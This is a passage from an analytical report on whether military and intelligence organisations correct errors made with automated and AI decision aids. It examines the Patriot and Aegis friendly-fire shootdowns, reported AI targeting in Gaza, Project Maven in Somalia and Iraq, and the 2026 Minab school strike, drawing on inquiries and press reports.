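The larger worry is how years of using such tools affect an agency. Toni Erskine of the Australian National University led a project on AI and the decision to go to war from 2022 to 2025, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. She lists four "complications" in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*. One is automation bias, which she thinks can make decision-makers less likely to use and maintain their own expertise. Another is that AI will alter organisational structures and chains of command, for better or worse.

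The argument about expertise is that analysts learn by drafting judgements and having senior colleagues critique them. If software writes the drafts, junior analysts get less practice at reasoning from raw reports, and are less able to spot the software's errors when they become senior themselves. The agency then unintentionally loses some of its ability to notice mistakes.

The other concern is that analysts who consult the same tool may drift towards the same interpretation, and readers will mistake their agreement for corroboration. Critics call this groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis applied to small, close-knit groups whose members suppress their doubts. Jervis thought the Iraq inquiries had used the word too loosely, because the analysts were spread across several agencies. Shared software could produce a similar conformity among people who never meet.

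There is little evidence that automated tools weaken analysts' skills or that shared software causes groupthink. Dorton's two participants described lost skills among their colleagues, but no decline was measured. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues interviewed six experienced analysts for *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* and advised designers not to interfere with the way analysts gain expertise, but this advice concerns a risk, not an observed loss. The nearest thing to evidence of groupthink through software is the simulation. Agencies reached a false consensus on Iraq without software causing it, so a future consensus among analysts who share a tool would not by itself prove that the tool was responsible.

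### Can education, challenge and audit trails contain the risk?

One reply, from within the Australian project, is that institutions can manage these dangers by educating staff, assigning a person or team to dispute judgements, and keeping audit trails. Staff would learn how models fail, possibly through role-playing games or specially written fiction. A red team, for example, disputes judgements by arguing the adversary's side or attacking a plan. An audit trail shows how people reached each judgement by recording who did what at each stage of the analysis.

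The best evidence for education is the comparison of West Point cadets with the public. Horowitz told Defense One that it suggests training against automation bias could be effective for military personnel. But in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the cadets' knowledge of AI did not predict fewer errors, so the study does not show what such a course should teach. Supporters of education also concede that trained analysts may become overconfident about catching mistakes, and that busy agencies may not release staff for refresher courses each time the tools change.

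Supporters of challenge functions argue from history that competition can keep analysts from settling on a machine's answer. In 1976 the CIA allowed outside experts, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, to contest its estimates of Soviet military power, and it eventually revised them. Later evidence showed that Team B had exaggerated several Soviet programmes, so the challenge changed the estimates but in important respects did not make them more accurate.

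Challengers may also favor a particular conclusion. Before the Iraq war, Douglas Feith's office at the Pentagon produced its own reading of the intelligence on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith defended this as healthy criticism of the CIA, while Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating the evidence to suit the administration. A red team therefore needs independence from people who want a particular conclusion, as well as from the analysts who wrote the estimate. In 2018, after the Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the war, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook that encouraged everyone to challenge decisions. The handbook addressed human conformity, and applying its approach to errors that come from software is so far an analogy.

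Software might also challenge analysts' judgements. The REASON programme at IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, aims to build a system that reviews analysts' draft reports, pointing out weak reasoning and suggesting evidence they have overlooked. An agency could presumably run such a system on old estimates as well as new drafts, which would address the gap that Directive 203 leaves. The cyber-intelligence experiment offers some support for the principle, if its result holds up. However, a system trained on the agency's own past reports might reproduce their assumptions.

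The evidence for audit trails is the most specific, though it comes from a single interview. An audit trail would have shown Dorton's participant whether the tool had missed the item or a person had dismissed it. But a trail also makes it easier to find someone to blame, and the sailor on the carrier lost confidence after one public mistake. To be useful, the trail would have to record the version of the tool and the reason for dismissing a flag, and managers would have to use it mainly to correct the system.

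In the same collection of policy briefs, the law professor Ashley Deeks recommends that Australia's defence department commit to deliberate, transparent reviews after AI errors in the field. Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, engineers at the Australian National University, propose deciding in advance which events in a system's life should trigger a new assessment of its risks. This has an advantage over relying on people to raise challenges, because the review would not depend on anyone becoming suspicious.

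### Following an estimate over time

None of these researchers followed an assessment from when it was first issued to a later revision. The interviews recorded what people remembered, the Turing researchers asked officials about practice, and the experiments measured performance on set tasks. Much of the Australian project rests on theory and historical analogy. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, for example, use thought experiments about the Cuban missile crisis to argue that AI could help leaders understand an adversary's fears.

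Directive 203 requires analysts to state when a major judgement has changed, so a researcher with access to classified files should be able to carry out the missing study. She could choose topics on which analysts worked with an AI tool and similar topics on which they did not, then measure the time between the first report that contradicted an estimate and the first product that revised it. She would also have to count the estimates that nobody revised, and check the revisions against what later turned out to be true, so that a mistaken revision like Team B's would not count as a success.

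## Patriot and Aegis: what two services learned from air-defence errors

When an air-defence crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, everyone involved learns of the mistake within hours or days. Because nobody has to search for the error, these accidents test the later steps of revision, starting with reopening the decision.

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile-defence system, and Aegis does similar work on Navy ships. Their radars follow objects in the sky, which crews call tracks. Software can label a track friendly, unknown or hostile and warn the crew of threats. In one mode the crew must approve each shot, so the system is a decision aid. In another mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

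### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming towards them. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, but the Tornado did not answer. The crew fired, killing its pilot and navigator.

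The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how Patriot's software labelled an aircraft as a missile. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and by features such as the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

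The crew had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal reported that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had engaged a ballistic missile the day before. Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which left the software no time to correct its misclassification of the Tornado. The board concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

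Other safeguards had already failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two IFF modes that could have identified the Tornado. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

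The British board listed Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and training as contributory factors, along with British and coalition failings over IFF and airspace planning. American investigators gave a narrower public explanation. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

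### The F/A-18

Patriot units changed their procedure almost at once. They kept the automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the change and what followed in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White in a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. Public accounts disagree about how this happened. According to US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself.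 Each team's report made the other teams more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track that matched no real missile or aircraft. The officer in charge at the command centre said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

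The difference affects what the Army needed to correct. Narrower criteria might keep software from mistaking a jet for a missile, but may do little about a phantom track produced by interference. The accounts also disagree about whether anyone decided to shoot. If Hawley is right, the standby procedure had turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

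The standby procedure is a clear example of single-loop learning. Commanders detected an error and changed what crews did within days, but they did not question the use of automatic mode. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. By December 2004 Central Command had said no disciplinary action was warranted.

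### What the inquiries blamed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Patriot, Aegis and other air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, an approach that suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

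The board's figures show why experience alone would not have taught Patriot crews to doubt the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. American Patriot units engaged those nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. They shot at only about one friendly flight in 20,000, yet friendly aircraft made up 18% of their targets. A crew could serve through the whole war without seeing the software mislabel an aircraft. The board also judged eight of the missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

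The Army's own boards were blunter about training, criticising an emphasis on "rote drills" over judgement and calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Their reports are classified, but Hawley quotes them in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a review of how the Army fitted the system to its operators.

### What the Army already knew

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly anything on the radar would have been an enemy warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Hawley and others who studied Patriot before it entered service in 1984 argued that its automatic logic handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army therefore initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

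The Gulf War of 1991 reversed that. Crews needed automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army was pleased with the results, although critics disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Anecdotal reports also described near misses with friendly aircraft. By 2002 Army doctrine made automatic engagement the default. In Argyris's terms this was double-loop learning, because the Army changed a governing rule in response to experience. However, the new rule was worse than the old one, and the Army had based it on a war in which nothing had visibly gone wrong.

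In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this course, but by his own account he failed to persuade system and training developers. The Army Research Institute published his related note, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, in 1994, nine years before the shootings. Patriot also misclassified tracks in operational tests. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the warning did not reach operator training. After 2003, a senior specialist on the investigating team told Hawley that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

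Hawley is judging an institution that ignored his advice, so he has an interest in showing that it should have listened. But the Defense Science Board and the British inquiry reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

### USS Vincennes

In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this as the opposite of the failure in the Patriot shootings. Aegis correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one, and the ship fired. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

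Kahn and colleagues write that the Vincennes crew did not seem to recognise the correct reading. If so, they cannot have rejected it out of algorithm aversion. Later Navy research on decisions under stress pointed to the design of the Aegis display and to confirmation bias among people who expected an attack. *Machine Failing* (2024) groups the Vincennes with the Patriot shootings as accidents rooted partly in how the military buys and develops software.

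The Aegis crew might have spared the airliner if it had trusted its software more, while the Patriot crew might have spared the Tornado if it had trusted its software less. An order to rely on automation more, or less, would therefore prevent one kind of accident but make the other more likely. Both crews lacked a quick way to tell whether the label in front of them was right.

### Who decides in the Army and the Navy

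Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems offer almost the same functions. Each can identify tracks automatically, pick out threats for a person to engage, or fire on its own unless a person intervenes. The two services use these functions differently.

The Army's 2002 doctrine set Patriot to automatic engagement because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. In the Navy, several qualified officers and sailors take part in identifying a track on Aegis, and they can do this manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. Navy training also stresses that the equipment can fail and that the people on watch are responsible.

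This comparison is limited because one of Kahn and colleagues' main sources on the Navy's attitude is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident. The manual cannot show what the ship's crew had learned, and its caution could even be a lesson from the accident. It also tells sailors who are short of time and cannot get a correct IFF reply to assume that the contact is hostile. Patriot's software and crew treated the Tornado in much the same way, so on this point the sceptical Navy and the trusting Army had a similar rule.

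Nor can three shootings show which arrangement is safer. Aegis ships and Patriot batteries face different threats and different numbers of friendly aircraft.

The Navy's record since then is mixed. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy first blamed the crew. Later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software, and the Navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on trained operators. The Navy thus revised its first judgement, moving the blame from the crew to the tool that had contributed to their mistake.

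On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, fired on two F/A-18s from her own carrier group in the Red Sea and hit one. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists several faults in the IFF displays and losses of the data link that shares aircraft positions. Sailors on watch did not clearly understand which functions were working, and reports of the failures did not move properly up the chain of command. The Washington Times (2025) adds that a new watch had just taken over and did not know about the IFF malfunction. Of the five steps, reporting was the one that failed. Somebody had presumably seen the faults, but the people deciding whether to fire lacked a clear account of them.

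The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025. Its investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose, but also found that action at several levels could have prevented it. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the investigating admiral wanted dozens of Navy units to receive the report so they could change their policies. Distributing the report would start the fifth step, but only the units' later procedures will show whether they changed anything.

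### What the Army changed after 2003

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, made the most drastic change. After the second shooting, it withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless it approved the shot. This counts as double-loop learning because it questioned who should decide, not merely how. The rule was also blunt, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission to fire. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the war never tested how much the rule would have weakened missile defence.

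In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how the shootings had become almost inevitable. The laboratory recommended rethinking the roles of crew and software so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and raising the expertise of crews. Vane's successor extended the project so that the researchers could help put the results into practice. The Army also developed a software release, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the deficiencies the war had exposed.

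| Change | Kind of learning | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby, automatic mode kept | Single-loop | Did not prevent the second shooting |
| Air Force approval for every shot | Double-loop: moved the authority to fire | Still in place in 2017 |
| Extra oversight of firing decisions, and acceptance that the system can be wrong | Double-loop: dropped an assumption | Hawley still counted the new attitude as perhaps the most important change in 2017 |
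| New software | Changed the tool, the start of a second loop | Similar errors recurred in tests of upgrades |
| 2003-style incidents added to training | Mostly single-loop: additions to older courses | Testers still found training inadequate in 2013 |
| Longer training and longer stays in crew jobs | Would have been double-loop | Not made to any substantial extent by 2017 |

Hawley's 2017 assessment of the reforms was mixed. Instructors, who had once told trainees to trust the system, now taught them to question its classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still left crew jobs before they became truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley therefore mainly faults the Army for never completing the reforms, rather than for letting them lapse.

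Independent testers support him on training. *Patriot*, a 2013 assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, found that training did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The same had been true in tests of the two previous software versions. The Army had also moved many of the unit's experienced operators to deploying units before the test. It had dealt with 14 of the office's 21 open recommendations, but not the one to improve Patriot training.

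Six years later, Patriot soldiers pointed to the same weakness. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission. Poor understanding of how the system works came first, and automation bias came second from last. Automation bias may have ranked low because the new training had worked. But the warrant officers, who specialise in the system, worried about it more than other groups did, so it may instead have ranked low because the others knew little. The groups were too small to show which explanation is right.

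A recent shootdown does not yet show whether the lessons held. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences brought down three American F-15Es, whose crews all ejected, according to Janes. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* notes that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, while anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. Neither account involves an American Patriot crew.

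### Did automation slow the correction?

The formal inquiries were slow, but automation explains little of the delay. The British report on the Tornado appeared 14 months after the shooting. The *Twenty-First Report* of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, attributes part of that time to a study of the aircraft's IFF and to American technical data in an incompatible format. Three days after the Tornado was lost, one British tank fired on another outside Basra and killed two soldiers. According to the committee, that case took 28 months, mostly because of a military police investigation and new evidence. This is only one comparison, but the inquiry that had to reconstruct what a computer did was faster.

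The delay in fixing IFF is a second one that Patriot's software did not cause. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the Board was puzzled why nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. A transponder makes no recommendations, so reliance on its advice cannot explain the delay. But Patriot's software treated a missing reply as evidence of a missile, so the long-tolerated IFF fault led it to label friendly aircraft as missiles without indicating doubt.

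Automation probably hindered revision most before 2003, because the system was right almost all the time and crews and commanders had little reason to reopen the decision to use automatic mode. In the F/A-18 case, if Central Command's account is correct, batteries using the same equipment appeared to confirm each other's error. According to Hawley, the developers treated misclassification as a reason to add more advanced technology, which left the crews no better prepared for the errors that remained.

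After 2003 the obstacles look more ordinary. Everybody accepted that the system could be wrong, and the Army still rotated soldiers out of crew jobs, as it did with other jobs. Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon buys equipment, in which officials settle the requirements at the start and leave most serious evaluation until just before the final milestones, when there is rarely time or money for a redesign. That would hinder the fifth step for any complicated weapon.

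The two explanations are not fully separate. Hawley argues that people commonly expect automation to reduce the need for skill, when it often increases that need. After 1991 the Army cut the training and experience of Patriot crews. If commanders made those cuts because the system seemed to need less from its operators, automation was part of the cause. But the whole Army was shrinking after the Cold War, so the cuts might have come anyway. Comparing Patriot crews with soldiers on less automated weapons over the same years would help show whether automation contributed, but the published inquiries looked only at Patriot.

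## Gaza and Somalia: whether strike results corrected the targeting

Unlike a Patriot crew that hits an allied jet, an air force that bombs the wrong house may never find out unless it investigates. The attackers see the explosion they expected, and the people who know the dead were not fighters are usually relatives in enemy territory.

### Battle damage assessment

Armed forces check the results of a strike through battle damage assessment. Analysts typically compare images from before and after, judge whether the weapon hit and how much damage it did, and advise whether to strike again. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, is a simplified fictional account of an AI-assisted attack. Battle damage assessment is the last of its six stages.

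After a strike, it is easier to assess the damage than to establish who was hit. Suppose software flags a truck as belonging to a militant group, and a missile destroys it. Drone video can confirm that the truck burned, but finding out that it carried farmers may require intercepted phone calls, hospital records or interviews with the families. Without that evidence, the military records the strike as a success. If developers later use those records to train or test the software, they will treat the mistake as a correct identification.

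Even a thorough assessment covers only the targets that the force attacked, so it can reveal civilians whom the software wrongly marked as fighters, but not fighters it failed to mark.

### What Lavender and the Gospel are reported to do

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have acknowledged using a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to find targets in Gaza. According to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the IDF said in a post of 2 November 2023 that the Directorate of Targets uses the system to produce targets rapidly from the latest intelligence.

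On 3 April 2024, the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call published a long account of how the IDF used Lavender to identify people to kill (Fortune, 2024). The account relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence personnel, who said that Lavender had at one stage identified 37,000 potential targets by their apparent links to Hamas.

One source described approving dozens of targets a day, spending 20 seconds on each, and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also includes this passage. At 20 seconds each, 50 targets would take about 17 minutes, so a shortage of time may not fully explain why the checks were so short. The organisation may have asked for very little checking.

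The sources also told +972 that the army checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's classifications by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then allowed units to rely on the system's lists. They said the army later stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior suspects, to save time.

If these accounts are accurate, the IDF knew roughly how often Lavender was wrong but gave up a way to identify the individual errors. An early sample also could not show whether accuracy changed later. One source said the length of the list depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and a broader definition could easily bring in more police officers and civil defence workers.

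The IDF disputed the reporting. It has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a spokesman as saying that no Hamas member "was automatically approved for attack with an expected 15-20 casualties" and that none was targeted with 100 expected civilian casualties. Neither of the spokesman's statements establishes whether analysts checked afterwards who had died.

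Neither side has published evidence that would settle this, such as strike logs or the results of the sample. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the IDF's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that a system like the Gospel plays a limited role in targeting, but found that later reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. The commentary is useful as expert judgement, but it does not independently confirm what the unnamed sources said.

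### The thresholds that commanders accepted

Later reporting gives commanders a larger part in the explanation. In December 2024 The Washington Post published the investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024). According to an extract on Slashdot, the IDF began the war with a database of targets compiled over years and turned to the Gospel to keep up the pace when those targets ran low.

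People familiar with IDF practice, including soldiers who had served in the war, told the Post that the military had greatly increased the number of civilian casualties it would accept. All Israel News' *IDF soldiers say AI system known as 'the Gospel' has led* reports that some of them also said automation enabled this shift by quickly generating many targets, including low-level militants. These sources are also unnamed.

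The IDF told the Post that the tools had, "if anything", reduced collateral damage and made a human-led process more accurate. In the NZ Herald's reprint of the article, an intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. This is compatible with the +972 account, since an officer can sign off after 20 seconds.

Commanders also decide how certain they need to be. When software scores people, the army treats anyone above a cut-off as a fighter. In a fictional example from Airwars, the cut-off is seven out of ten. Lowering it lengthens the list and usually adds mistakes, even though the software has not changed.

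The cut-off affects what commanders can learn from a post-strike check. If they have accepted a list that is 90% correct and the check finds that one person in ten was not a fighter, the result is what they expected and gives them no reason to retrain the software. They would raise the cut-off only if they reconsidered how many such deaths were acceptable. In Argyris's terms, correcting the software's scores is single-loop learning, while questioning the accepted error rate is double-loop learning.

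Evidence of how the army worked in Gaza before automation is limited. The claim that the army dropped a check implies that it used to carry one out, but this too comes from the unnamed sources. Commanders can also loosen casualty limits without any software, so the Post's account does not show how much of the change automation caused.

### Project Maven and its arrival in Somalia

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017, when it was worried about China's growing military technology. Its developers trained computer-vision software to detect objects such as people and vehicles in drone video and other images. Google was an early partner but withdrew after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter, as Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* recounts. The data company Palantir took over. Its Maven Smart System combines many sources of data on one map, and American forces relied on it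 to choose targets in Iran in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The American military deployed Maven much earlier than outsiders knew. The developers first trained its software on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson writes in her book *Project Maven* that Maven arrived at Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by American special forces, in December 2017. Airwars had written as recently as March 2026 that Maven's first major deployment followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

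*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) uses Manson's date to divide Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia into two periods. The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The counts in the table come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the full article, and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

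| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years up to December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The greater number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 come from the higher number of deaths per strike.

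The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The shares are one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31). If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference this large between the shares roughly one time in four.

### Whether the comparison can isolate the software

The comparison cannot separate Maven's effects from those of other changes in the American campaign. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", as The Intercept (2019) reported. This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also allowed officers further down the chain of command to approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively. Shabibi acknowledges all these factors.

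The new rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's earlier period includes both strict and loose rules. Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived. Airwars recorded 19 strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse. If that count is comparable with the 64 strikes in the table, more than 40 of them took place in 2017, before Maven could have contributed. The software may well have helped sustain the later increase by finding targets faster.

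Airwars took most of its pre-2019 Somalia records from another organisation, according to its *US Forces in Somalia*. The later period therefore includes a year that Airwars covered itself, and a more thorough search for local reports could have raised that year's count of civilian deaths.

The largest gap is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may have involved no Maven output. A stronger design would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same months, but Shabibi's article concedes that a large enough sample of cases is almost impossible to obtain.

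His main conclusion, which the figures support, is more modest. He finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. The data are too weak to establish whether Maven caused deaths or saved lives, and civilian harm under the looser rules might have been higher or lower without it.

According to Manson, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because the models were trained on footage from there. Palantir replied to the investigation that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but its published reply contains no figures. The article includes no response from the Pentagon.

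### Did errors reach the software or the rules?

There is no documented case in Gaza or Somalia of a mistaken strike leading anyone to change the targeting software or the rules for using it. The reasons differ between the two, and only some of them concern what outsiders can see.

In Somalia, the US military sometimes corrected its accounts of strikes. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the campaign, first reported that a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 had killed five terrorists. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead. In 2020 it began publishing quarterly reports on allegations of civilian harm, and in the first it acknowledged two more civilian deaths, from a February 2019 strike, according to TRT World's *US admits to killing civilians during air strike in Somalia*.

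These corrections changed the casualty record but apparently not the targeting process. The Pentagon's inquiry into the El Buur strike found that staff had followed standard procedures, Sahan Journal reports, so it gave commanders little reason to change them. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, an anonymous drone pilot and strike analyst who served in Somalia that year said the vetting of strikes had "almost no quality control". Both strikes took place after Maven reached Somalia, but there is no public evidence that it played a part in either.

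The American military also left errors uninvestigated before it had AI. The Rainforest Journalism Fund cites a 2020 study that found most civilian-casualty incidents since the September 2001 attacks had not been investigated. Software cannot be the main reason for a practice that began well before 2017, though it could make the results harder to interpret.

During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results.

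If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which people then wrongly treated as a threat. The alert would therefore pass a check of detection accuracy. To learn from the strike, reviewers would need to ask how the alert affected the commander's judgement, but outsiders did not know that Maven was involved until Manson's book appeared in 2026.

The strongest evidence of missing feedback comes from Iraq. In February 2024 American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM) said that Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that one strike had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the cause, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that AI had been used, then said CENTCOM had "no way of knowing" whether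 this was one of the strikes the technology officer had mentioned.

If CENTCOM cannot tell whether a strike used Maven, it cannot trace a wrongful death to a faulty detection and correct the software. The military says that it cannot establish this link itself, so the problem is more than secrecy. Airwars reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. Better records seem possible, because the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which adopted Maven, has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI.

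The +972 sources allege that in Gaza the IDF stopped collecting the information it could have learned from, at least for junior suspects. If so, there was little feedback for outsiders to see. Otherwise, the IDF has results that could refute the allegation but has not published them.

AFRICOM's routine reporting was the best public source on Somalia, but it has ended. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, writes that the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. AFRICOM still assesses some allegations of civilian harm. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, the command found that the evidence of civilian deaths from strikes near Jamaame in November 2025 did not meet its standard of proof, but said it could resume the assessment if new information emerged.

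## The Minab school strike: an outdated target record that was not corrected

Outsiders could seldom trace mistaken strikes in Gaza and Somalia to their causes. The American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is easier to trace because an analyst had noted seven years earlier that the site had changed.

The strike took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. The Pentagon investigated it but had published no findings by mid-October, so the public account rests mostly on officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and The New York Times. Many other outlets repeat these accounts, so their agreement adds little confirmation.

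### From naval compound to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The building used to be inside the base, and satellite images that Amnesty International and The New York Times (2026) examined show how it became separate. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* gives officials' account of what American intelligence recorded.

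| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building and the base share one compound | The site is listed as a military facility |
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up, watchtowers come down and three public entrances open | No change |
| 2018 | Images show bright walls, a football pitch and rows for school assembly | No change |
| 2019 | The school is visibly separate from the base | An analyst notes the changes in a separate system, but the target database stays the same |
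| After 2019 | The school has a website and uses social media | Staff review the building more than once, but the target database stays the same |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school | The building is still a military target |

The missiles struck at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian school week. Bloomberg's sources described two Tomahawk cruise missiles, while Just Security, a law and policy forum, counts three strikes. The missiles apparently hit their planned target. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps to develop targets, had labelled the school building as military in the data it passed to CENTCOM, which was running the war.

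The age of the imagery may explain less of the error than it seems to. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the football pitch and the painted walls were already visible. Either nobody looked at the images closely, or somebody did and accepted the label that came with them, and newer images would not have helped much in either case.

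### The number of dead

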